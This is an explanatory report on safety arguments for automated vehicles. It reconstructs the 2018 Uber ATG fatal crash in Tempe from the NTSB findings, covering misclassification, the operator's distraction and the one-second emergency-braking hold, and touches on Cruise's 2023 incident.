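# Automated driving safety arguments after the Uber ATG and Cruise incidents

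## What is a safety argument for an automated vehicle?

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet down a San Francisco street after a human-driven car knocked her into its path, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024).

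Uber ATG and Cruise had each judged their vehicles safe enough for public roads. A safety argument is the reasoning behind such a judgement. It connects evidence, such as test results, analyses and operating records, to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. To follow a safety argument, a reader needs to know roughly what the system does and who is responsible for it when it fails.

### The automated driving system

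An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the usual source of vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). An ADS belongs to Levels 3 to 5. Adaptive cruise control is only Level 1 because the human still does most of the driving. The levels do not cover the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, which acts only for a moment. In an ADS, however, avoiding crashes is part of the driving task, so a developer cannot treat emergency braking as optional.

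Most ADSs work as a chain of stages. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described one example, Uber ATG's, in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car sensed its surroundings with eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar, which used laser light to measure distance and had a range of over 100 metres. It found its position by matching sensor data to a detailed map made in advance. Software then detected objects and classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". A tracking stage linked successive detections of the same object to work out its speed and heading.

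Next, the prediction stage generated possible paths for each object from its tracking history and a "goal" typical of its class. For instance, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. The planning stage started from the mapped route and changed it if a predicted path crossed the car's own. The last stage, control, turned the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

Each stage uses the previous stage's output with little checking. If the classifier labels a person as a vehicle, the prediction stage will assign her a vehicle's goal, and the planner may find no conflict, even though every component except the classifier worked as designed.

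Engineers nearly always train the detection and classification stages on recordings in which people have marked the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Tracking has traditionally relied on hand-written estimation formulas, and control still mostly does. For prediction and planning, older systems rely on written rules and scoring formulas, while newer ones increasingly learn from recorded driving. Uber ATG's system assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other" and treated them as stationary, which looks like a hand-written rule. Some recent designs drop most of these stages. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) concerns vision-language-action models, which learn to produce driving actions from images and text. Because a trained network usually has no written rule that a reviewer can read and object to, the safety argument has to rely more on testing.

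### Who takes over

A test vehicle normally carries a safety operator, who watches the road and takes over when the ADS errs. Uber ATG required its operators to hold their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. The rules California adopted in 2026, set out in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Order to Adopt*, require the operator to sit in the driver's seat and be able to take control immediately.

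A driverless vehicle has nobody in the driver's seat, but it usually has remote assistance: staff outside the vehicle who advise or instruct the ADS over a data link. California distinguishes the remote assistant, who can give the ADS information, set it a new goal or alert it to the need to stop, from the remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. The state also requires developers to report the average and maximum delay on the link to the assistant. Remote assistance is useful when a car is stuck behind a delivery van, but it is a poor safeguard when a person steps into the road two seconds ahead.

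If a fleet with safety operators drives for a year without hitting anyone, that record reflects the ADS and the operators together. The operators' interventions will have hidden some of the failures that a driverless car would have to handle without human help. California requires developers to move from testing with a safety operator to driverless testing, and then to commercial deployment. Mishra (2026) reports for Reuters that each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

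### From argument to safety case

A safety case is a documented safety argument together with its evidence, for a stated system and use. The definition in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) likewise ties the claim of acceptable safety to the system's purpose and where it will operate. This restriction matters because a safety case for a shuttle on a closed campus does little to show that the same shuttle is safe downtown.

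Car makers used to collect the documents required by the relevant standards and treat the complete set as proof of safety. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), this is no longer enough for automated driving, because someone has to argue how each piece of evidence contributes to safety. Even accurate test reports may not establish whether the car will stop for a child.

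Regulators have also moved toward safety cases. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Adoption does not by itself make the rules binding in the United States. Each signatory country goes through its own process and may decline them, according to the January *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Developers including Uber ATG have also published safety-case frameworks, and the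 UL 4600 standard covers what a safety case should address.

California is unusually concrete in requiring a safety case to show that the ADS "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The last term covers further harm to someone already hurt in a crash. The California DMV accepted in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no single overarching standard exists for these systems, so developers must explain which standards and methods they used. It also expects them to keep refining the safety case throughout the life of the ADS.

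Three further concepts do much of the work inside a safety case.

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, and for measures against them. Engineers typically take each function in each driving situation and ask what would happen if the function were missing, late or wrong. They rate how bad the outcome would be and how often the situation arises, then choose a measure to address it. The safety argument needs evidence that each measure works. If the measure against a missed pedestrian is a second sensor, for example, there must be evidence that the second sensor works when the first one fails. The argument therefore covers only the hazards on the list.

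The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is meant to drive. In Tempe, Uber ATG limited its cars to mapped routes without highways and to 45 mph, and excluded heavy rain and snow but not darkness. A developer can narrow the ODD to avoid a hard problem, but only within limits. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* calls for a demonstration that the vehicle drives safely inside the conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Uber ATG's software could enforce the map boundary, but the operator had to watch the weather. No software can enforce a condition such as "no pedestrians away from crosswalks", because it depends on what pedestrians do.

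A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually stopped, that an ADS should reach when it cannot or should not continue. The standard example is pulling over after a sensor fault. The definition specifies the final state but not how the vehicle should reach it, and that gap mattered in San Francisco. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the robotaxi drove on instead of making an emergency stop because it had incorrectly determined the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

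### A small example

Suppose the claim is "the vehicle does not strike pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks", and the vehicle is a test vehicle travelling at up to 45 mph. A real safety case would instead claim a maximum rate of such collisions within a stated operational design domain (ODD), because nobody can prove that they will never happen. This example keeps the simpler wording to show the structure of the argument.

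| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The ADS detects a person on the roadway at least 40 metres ahead, by day and by night | Road recordings with hand-marked pedestrians, broken down by lighting, clothing and anything the person pushes or carries |
| The ADS predicts a path across the lane for a person who is walking into it | Replays of recorded crossings that compare the predicted path with the real one |
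| The planner brakes or steers in time once the two paths meet | Simulations with varied walking speeds and sight lines; track tests with a moving dummy |
| The brakes deliver the deceleration that the planner assumes | Measurements on wet and dry roads, with worn as well as new tyres |
| The safety operator intervenes if the ADS does not | In-car video of where operators look; measured takeover times |

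The figure of 40 metres comes from the stopping distance. At 45 mph a car travels about 20.1 metres each second. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake hard enough to slow by a steady 7 metres per second squared. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 20.1² / (2 × 7), which is about 29 metres. Half a second for the software to react adds another 10 metres. One more second of delay anywhere in the chain would add a further 20 metres, and the first sub-claim would then have to specify detection at 60 metres.

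The table assumes that the ADS keeps the same label on a person from one moment to the next. If that assumption is false, the argument fails. Uber ATG's system assigned no preset goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross only by using her observed movement, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the system ignored her tracking history when predicting her path. It could therefore repeatedly treat a person whose label kept changing as a new, stationary object.

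The argument could fail even if all the evidence in the first two rows were sound. The recordings might show that the ADS detects people in nearly every frame, and the replays might show good predictions for people it had labelled correctly throughout. Neither test covers the connection between detection and prediction. If the assumption fails, the planner has no crossing path to respond to, and the pedestrian's safety depends on the operator alone. In Tempe, the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

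*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* cites a complete published safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that uses machine learning. SMIRK performs only one function, far fewer than a whole ADS.

### Three ways the argument can fail

The simplest failure in a safety argument is a hazard that nobody considered. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's finding that Uber ATG's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB's fuller technical account, the software could sometimes predict a midblock crossing but had no explicit provision for one. An omission like this is hard to spot by reading the argument, because an argument with a missing hazard looks just as complete as one without. California sensibly asks developers to explain how their testing covers "unknown unsafe" scenarios as well as known ones, though no developer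 can ever fully satisfy this request.

In other cases the hazard is on the list, but the evidence does not support the claim. The tests may cover the wrong conditions. Daylight tests with a dummy shaped like an upright adult are weak evidence about how a car will respond to a woman pushing a bicycle at night. There may also be too little testing. Suppose a car drives 50,000 miles, California's minimum for a light vehicle in each phase, and hits no pedestrian. If each mile has an independent probability *p* of a strike, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^50,000, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 3 in 50,000. The clean record therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates worse than about one strike every 17,000 miles. Fatal crashes on US roads happen on the order of once in a hundred million miles, so the mileage rule is a reasonable requirement for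 moving between phases but cannot support a claim about deaths.

A neatly presented safety case can hide weak evidence. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a top-level goal into subgoals and attaches evidence to each. It helps reviewers find subgoals that have no support, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that it offers limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

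The remaining failure occurs when the organisation does not do what it claims to do in the argument. The last row of the table depends on operators who watch the road and on managers who check that they do. Uber ATG had cameras in its cars and could review its operators' behaviour afterwards, but the NTSB found that it rarely did so. It had also cut the crew from two operators to one. Better perception software would not have fixed this part of the argument. The remedy is a safety management system (SMS), meaning an organisation's policies, risk procedures, checks and training for managing safety. Both California and the new UN regulation now require one.

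A safety argument also covers what a company does after a crash. A Californian safety case must describe how the developer will share information about incidents with outsiders, including the DMV where appropriate. Cruise acknowledged that the DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 partly because, in the department's account, the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise then commissioned a two-part review. Exponent wrote 86 pages on the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote 109, largely on who knew what and whom they told. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used both parts to reconstruct the incident.

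## Why did Uber ATG's test vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg?

Uber ATG's car detected Elaine Herzberg early enough to stop. Its radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before the collision, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and the automated driving system (ADS) tracked her until impact. But the software predicted her path incorrectly for more than four of those seconds, and the safety operator was looking down for most of the 5.6 seconds.

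At 9:58 on a Sunday night, the car, a modified 2017 Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. It was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand through lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. Herzberg, who was 49, was walking the bicycle from the central median toward the right-hand kerb. Her path crossed the beginnings of two turn lanes, then the left through lane, then the car's lane.

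Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. But the median also had an X of red brick that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the brick with rocks after the crash. Crossing at that spot was illegal but not unusual. Herzberg's daughter said that the two of them had often crossed there, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

### The last six seconds

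The NTSB reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data. "Other" means an unknown object, and "static" means the software predicted no movement.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static; not in the car's path | Nothing |
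| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | Nothing in response to her |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path | Nothing in response to her |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | Nothing in response to her |
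| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's lane | ADS plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer works; ADS begins a one-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | ADS sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel, which disengages the ADS |
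| 0 | about 39 | – | – | Impact |

The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph for a right turn at the next intersection, not to avoid Herzberg. It had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. The data do not show whether the gentler slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact ever began. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the collision.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a stationary object on the left side of the lane, so it planned to steer past her on the right. But she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds she had closed the gap the plan depended on.

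### Why the software never predicted that she would cross

The ADS reported no sensor or system fault during the trip, so the explanation lies in how the software used the sensor data. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* in the NTSB investigation's public docket, the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history and treated her as a new object each time it reclassified her.

In the table, the prediction after a change of label is usually "static", because a new object has only one recorded position, which gives neither speed nor direction. Once the label had held for another reading or so, the software had a little history and predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane. Then the label changed again and the process restarted. Over the 5.6 seconds, the software recorded Herzberg's steady walk across the road as a series of short, unrelated tracks. Most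 were too brief to show that she was moving sideways, since a walking person covers less than 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

The NTSB described this rule as part of the design without explaining why ATG adopted it. One plausible engineering reason is that a sudden change of label can mean the tracker has jumped from one object to another, in which case the old positions would be misleading. But the rule's drawback is that it most affects the objects that are hardest to classify, for which a record of actual movement is most useful.

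The lost history explains only part of the error. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying Herzberg as a bicycle, so it had a full second of unbroken history of her moving across the lane at walking pace. It still predicted that she would continue along the left lane. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to her observed movement. At 1.2 seconds it registered a danger because she was now in front of the car, but it still had not detected that she was crossing.

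The software would not have assigned Herzberg the right goal under any available label, because it assigned no goal even to a "pedestrian" who was not at a crosswalk. Yet ATG knew that people cross roads in the middle of the block. A separate part of the company trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves.

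ATG's driving record gave little sign of the gap. Its fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. Between September 2016 and the crash, the company logged 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. None involved striking a pedestrian, but a list of crashes doesn't show whether the software had coped with the jaywalkers it met or the operators had stepped in.

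It is less clear why the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalkers. Elsewhere it wrote that the ADS could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and that identifying objects is hard for any such system. These explanations do not fit together well, because a missing goal would explain a bad prediction of her path but not obviously a wrong label. The reason may simply be that a person pushing a bicycle, seen side-on at night, has a shape that is hard to classify, but the investigation did not establish this.

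After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross midblock. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. ATG reported that the new software correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, when she was about 88 metres away, predicted her crossing, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to avoid her. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because ATG ran the test itself, on a crash whose details it already knew, with software that contained other changes as well. The new version also recognised her as a pedestrian early, so the replay does not show how it would respond to someone whose classification keeps changing.

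### What the safety operator was doing

Rafaela Vasquez, then 44, had worked as an ATG operator since June 2017 and had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. A camera inside the car recorded her, and the NTSB found that she spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap before the crash. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final look began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

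Video from before the trip showed the operator taking a phone from a backpack and putting it in the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Records that police obtained from the streaming provider showed her account playing a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, which covered the whole drive. No picture shows the screen as she looked at it, so the case that she was watching the programme rests on where she had put the phone, where she was looking, and what was streaming.

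Vasquez gave NTSB investigators a different account. She said that her personal phone was in her purse, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet on which operators recorded problems with the ADS. But the tablet's log shows no input from her, and no prompt requiring one, in the final 19 minutes. According to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later argued that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber staff on her work phone, which was on her right knee, while the programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. In both accounts she was not watching the road. The lawyers' version fits the direction of her gaze better, but it puts both phones in different places from where she had told investigators they were.

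The dashcam video that first shaped public opinion was misleading. It shows Herzberg appearing out of darkness about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour found the road considerably brighter than the recording suggests. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said it would have been difficult to avoid in any mode, given how Herzberg came from the shadows. But in a police test four nights after the crash, an officer driving the same Volvo at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) reported that police eventually called the crash "entirely avoidable".

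The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. When the radar first detected her, the car was still finishing a bend, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet away, as she stepped into the left through lane. Full braking begun within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The NTSB's estimate also allows for the operator seeing her somewhat earlier.

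Those figures look cautious. At 44 mph the car travelled about 64.5 feet per second, and police measured its braking on that road at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared. Its stopping distance was therefore 64.5² / (2 × 29.6), or about 70 feet. If the operator had taken the full 1.9 seconds, the car would have travelled 123 feet before braking and stopped roughly 50 feet short of Herzberg. The Tempe police calculated a margin of more than 42 feet in their reconstruction. These calculations strongly support the finding that a watchful operator could probably have prevented the crash.

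### The probable cause

The NTSB named one probable cause, followed by the factors that contributed to it, in this order:

1. Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the ADS because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. This was the probable cause.
2. ATG had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk.
3. ATG's oversight of its operators was ineffective.
4. ATG lacked adequate mechanisms against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails.
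5. Herzberg, while impaired, crossed the road outside a crosswalk.
6. The Arizona Department of Transportation's oversight of automated vehicle testing was insufficient.

The Board attributed the second, third and fourth items to ATG's inadequate safety culture. On the fifth, it concluded from the methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood that she was impaired, but it found only a possible link between the drug and her decision to cross.

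The misclassification and the failed predictions, which take up so much of the investigation, do not appear by name on the NTSB's list of causes. The NTSB reasoned that a test vehicle's software will make mistakes while it is being developed, so safety depends on the layers around it meant to catch them. In this view, ATG's fault was to run software with known kinds of weakness and too few of these layers, after also switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The list covers the software's errors under "safety risk". Its first item is the failure of the operator, who was the only layer left.

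The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability when it determines a probable cause, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement calling the crash predictable and avoidable and attributing "complacency" to both ATG's managers and Vasquez.

### The criminal case

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so the case went to Yavapai County to avoid a possible conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a one-page letter on 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She judged that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat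 would or should have seen, and sent the case back to Maricopa County. The letter came more than eight months before the NTSB published its findings about ATG's safety culture.

On 15 September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. Her lawyers fought the charge for nearly three years. They claimed that police and prosecutors had given the grand jury false information about the television programme, as ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* reported.

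The case ended on 28 July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. The judge accepted a plea agreement for three years of supervised probation; Vasquez's lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. According to Wired, Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and with her parents and son some months later. Because of the settlements, the plea and Polk's letter, no jury considered Uber's conduct or decided which phone Vasquez had been looking at.

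### Did the blame fall on the right party?

The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had one job, which was to keep her eyes on the road. Some of her former colleagues agreed. One operator whom ATG had fired for taking a photograph at work told Wired that her conduct was far worse than his.

Vasquez's lawyers replied that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by leaving her to supervise the car alone. In an earlier motion, they argued that the company, with help from Arizona's governor and the Tempe police, had knowingly put the public at risk to keep up with its competitors, Phoenix New Times reported. The motion drew heavily on the NTSB's report, which named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. A technical program manager at ATG had raised similar concerns during the police investigation, in a 48-minute phone call to the lead detective, arguing among other things that Vasquez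 would take too much of the blame and that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to get cars on the road.

In *Death By Uber 4*, part of a critique of the investigations, Green finds the NTSB's ranking of causes inexplicable. The NTSB had itself written that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Green argues that if a loss of vigilance is inevitable after 72 uneventful laps, it makes little sense to name Vasquez as the cause and Uber ATG, which relied on her, as a contributor. In the opening part of the critique, on the website Visual Expert, he also faults the police for comparing Vasquez with an ordinary driver and ignoring the documented decline in performance among people who supervise self-driving cars.

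This objection is strong against the ranking, but less strong against the claim that Vasquez did something wrong. Research on vigilance explains why an operator's attention drifts, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a programme throughout the drive, if she was watching it. The NTSB blurred this difference when it described her distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. The Arizona State Law Journal article asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That question would be fair for an operator who waited for the car's alert, which came a fifth of a second before impact. But ATG had told its operators to watch the road themselves, and an operator who did so would have had seconds to respond.

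Vasquez's conduct may have deserved punishment, which was a matter for criminal law. A safety argument has to cover what happens when an operator looks away, because sooner or later one will. ATG kept 40 of these Volvos in Tempe, all running the same software, and the safety of a pedestrian crossing mid-block in front of any of them depended on whether the operator happened to be looking up.

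## Why would a developer hold back emergency braking?

Uber ATG's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg, but it held off braking for the next second. ATG had built in that delay because it was worried about false-positive braking, which means braking for an obstacle that is absent or poses no threat. The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard at every sign of danger will mostly brake unnecessarily, which can endanger anyone close behind it, such as a motorcyclist.

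### Why most alarms are false

Hard braking is rough on passengers. A BuzzFeed News reporter felt carsick after about ten minutes in one of ATG's cars, and audio equipment flew off the seat when the car braked for a turning motorcycle (*My Not Too Fast, Not Too Furious Ride In A Self-Driving Uber*).

Needless braking puts people behind the car in greater danger. In 25 of ATG's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, according to the NTSB. That count does not show how many of these rear-end crashes followed a needless stop, and drivers run into the back of ordinary cars too. Still, an engineer who read the list would have had more reason to fear braking too much than too little.

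Needless stops are hard to avoid because real emergencies are so rare. Take a hypothetical fleet that drives 100,000 miles in a city at an average of 25 mph. It meets ten real emergencies, in which only hard braking will prevent a collision. The software checks the road ten times a second, which comes to 144 million checks. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of the real emergencies and raises a false alarm on only one check in a million. It will then raise 9.9 true alarms on average and 144 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

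9.9 / (9.9 + 144) ≈ 6.4 per cent.

Software that is right 999,999 times in a million is therefore wrong about fifteen times out of sixteen when it calls for the brakes. (Real false alarms come in clusters, because a misleading shadow lasts for many checks. The example counts each cluster as one alarm.)

Waiting makes it much easier to tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose that 95 per cent of false alarms disappear within a second, as the car gets closer and its sensors get a better view, while all the real ones persist. About 7 false alarms then remain alongside 9.9 real ones, and the chance that a surviving alarm is real rises to 58 per cent. However, the car loses a second of braking in every real emergency.

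### ATG's one-second hold

ATG called this delay "action suppression". It applied only to emergencies, which ATG defined by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. The NTSB gives the limits as a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), about three-quarters of what the Volvo could manage on that road, and a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, and it is high when a driver stamps on the brake pedal.

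If avoiding the collision required more than either limit allowed, the ADS withheld braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety operator had a chance to take over. The ADS did not alert the operator when this delay began.

If the hazard was still there afterwards, the ADS checked whether braking within its limits could now avoid the collision. If it could, the ADS braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

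These rules work badly together. If avoiding an obstacle required more than the permitted braking at the start of the one-second hold, it would require even more at the end, because a car at 43 mph travels 19 metres in that time. The ADS would therefore brake hard after the hold only if something had changed, for example if the pedestrian had moved partly out of the way or the software had corrected its estimate of her position. If nothing had changed after a second of checking, the alarm was more likely to be real than before, yet the design called for the gentlest response in that case.

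The NTSB accepted part of ATG's reasoning, writing that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable because a system under development will raise false alarms. It objected to combining that delay with a policy of not braking to make a crash less severe, because together they removed protection that a test on public roads needed.

After the crash, ATG gradually shortened the delay, then removed it. It also let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20. ATG told the NTSB that these changes had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence on whether the delay had been necessary at 45 mph in Tempe.

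### The Volvo system that ATG switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with a collision avoidance system, City Safety, which warned the driver of an imminent collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and could avoid or soften collisions with them at speeds up to 43 mph. It worked when a person was driving, but switched off automatically whenever ATG's software took control.

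ATG and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for turning off City Safety, Volvo's emergency braking system, during automated driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system's commands to follow if both sent them. These were real engineering problems, but ATG and Volvo had solved them by the time ATG resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. ATG had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority in which circumstances. City Safety has stayed on during automated driving since then.

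Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe. Its engineers used the car's known position and speed and created 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, varying her pace and angle to fit the video. In the simulation, the system recognised her as a hazard at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and began braking at 1.4 seconds. Without driver input, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

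Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at or slightly above the top of City Safety's stated range for pedestrians. Physical tests offer some support for the result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a standard 2017 XC90 at the correct speed toward a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reported that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP found that a Volvo saloon with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph.

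In the simulation, City Safety began braking only 0.2 seconds before ATG's own software registered the emergency. By then the ADS was barely behind City Safety in detecting the danger, but the two systems would respond very differently.

### What the lost second was worth

At 43 mph a car travels 19.2 metres per second, so with 1.2 seconds left it is about 23 metres from the point of impact. If it brakes at a constant 7 metres per second squared, its speed at that point follows from

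v² = 19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23,

which gives about 6.8 metres per second, or 15 mph. If it waits a second first, only 3.8 metres remain, and the same formula gives about 40 mph. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so the car arrives with roughly seven times as much energy after the delay as it would have without it.

This calculation assumes a steady 43 mph at the start, a pedestrian who stays in the car's path, and brakes that reach full force instantly. The last assumption matters because, under ATG's jerk limit, the ADS needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, longer than the time it had left. The table shows the effect of changing each limit.

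| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| 9 m/s² at once (the full braking police measured), from 1.2 seconds before | Stops 2 to 3 metres short |
| 7 m/s² at once, from 1.2 seconds before | 15 mph |
| Builds to 7 m/s² at the post-crash jerk limit, from 1.2 seconds before | 22 mph |
| Builds toward 7 m/s² at the original jerk limit, from 1.2 seconds before | 34 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once, from 0.2 seconds before | 40 mph |

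The delay was only part of the problem. If ATG had removed it but kept the original jerk limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 34 mph. The top row is optimistic because real brakes don't respond instantly, but it suggests that the cap on braking force may have been the difference between a near miss and a collision.

The actual impact speed was 39 mph, slightly below the table's last row, because the car was already slowing for its turn. Using the recorded speeds instead of a steady 43 mph reduces the distance to about 22 metres and raises the 15 mph figure to 17 or 18 mph.

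A published estimate looks less favourable to braking. UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes Humphreys, who calculated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the 1.3 seconds given in the NTSB's preliminary report. That is about right for the speed after 1.3 seconds, but a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot and keeps slowing on the way. In the 15 mph case, it would have arrived more than half a second later than without braking, and a person walking at an ordinary pace would have moved another 80 centimetres in that time. That might have been enough for Herzberg to get clear, which is how most of Volvo's simulated collisions were avoided.

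### Was it about a smoother ride?

The NTSB gave the first official explanation in its preliminary report in May 2018. According to the report, emergency braking was off while the computer was driving "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). That phrase could mean a danger to traffic or an unpleasant ride.

Later that year Business Insider published an account that leaned toward the second reading. It relied on internal documents and seven unnamed current and former employees. By this account, engineers were asked in a November 2017 product document to think about "rider-experience metrics", with only one "bad experience" allowed per ride at a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. A few weeks afterwards they restored some of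 the swerving but not the hard braking. Employees said that ATG's leaders feared for the project and wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to take a demonstration ride around April. Business Insider reported that the wish to impress him was part of the motive for the braking decision.

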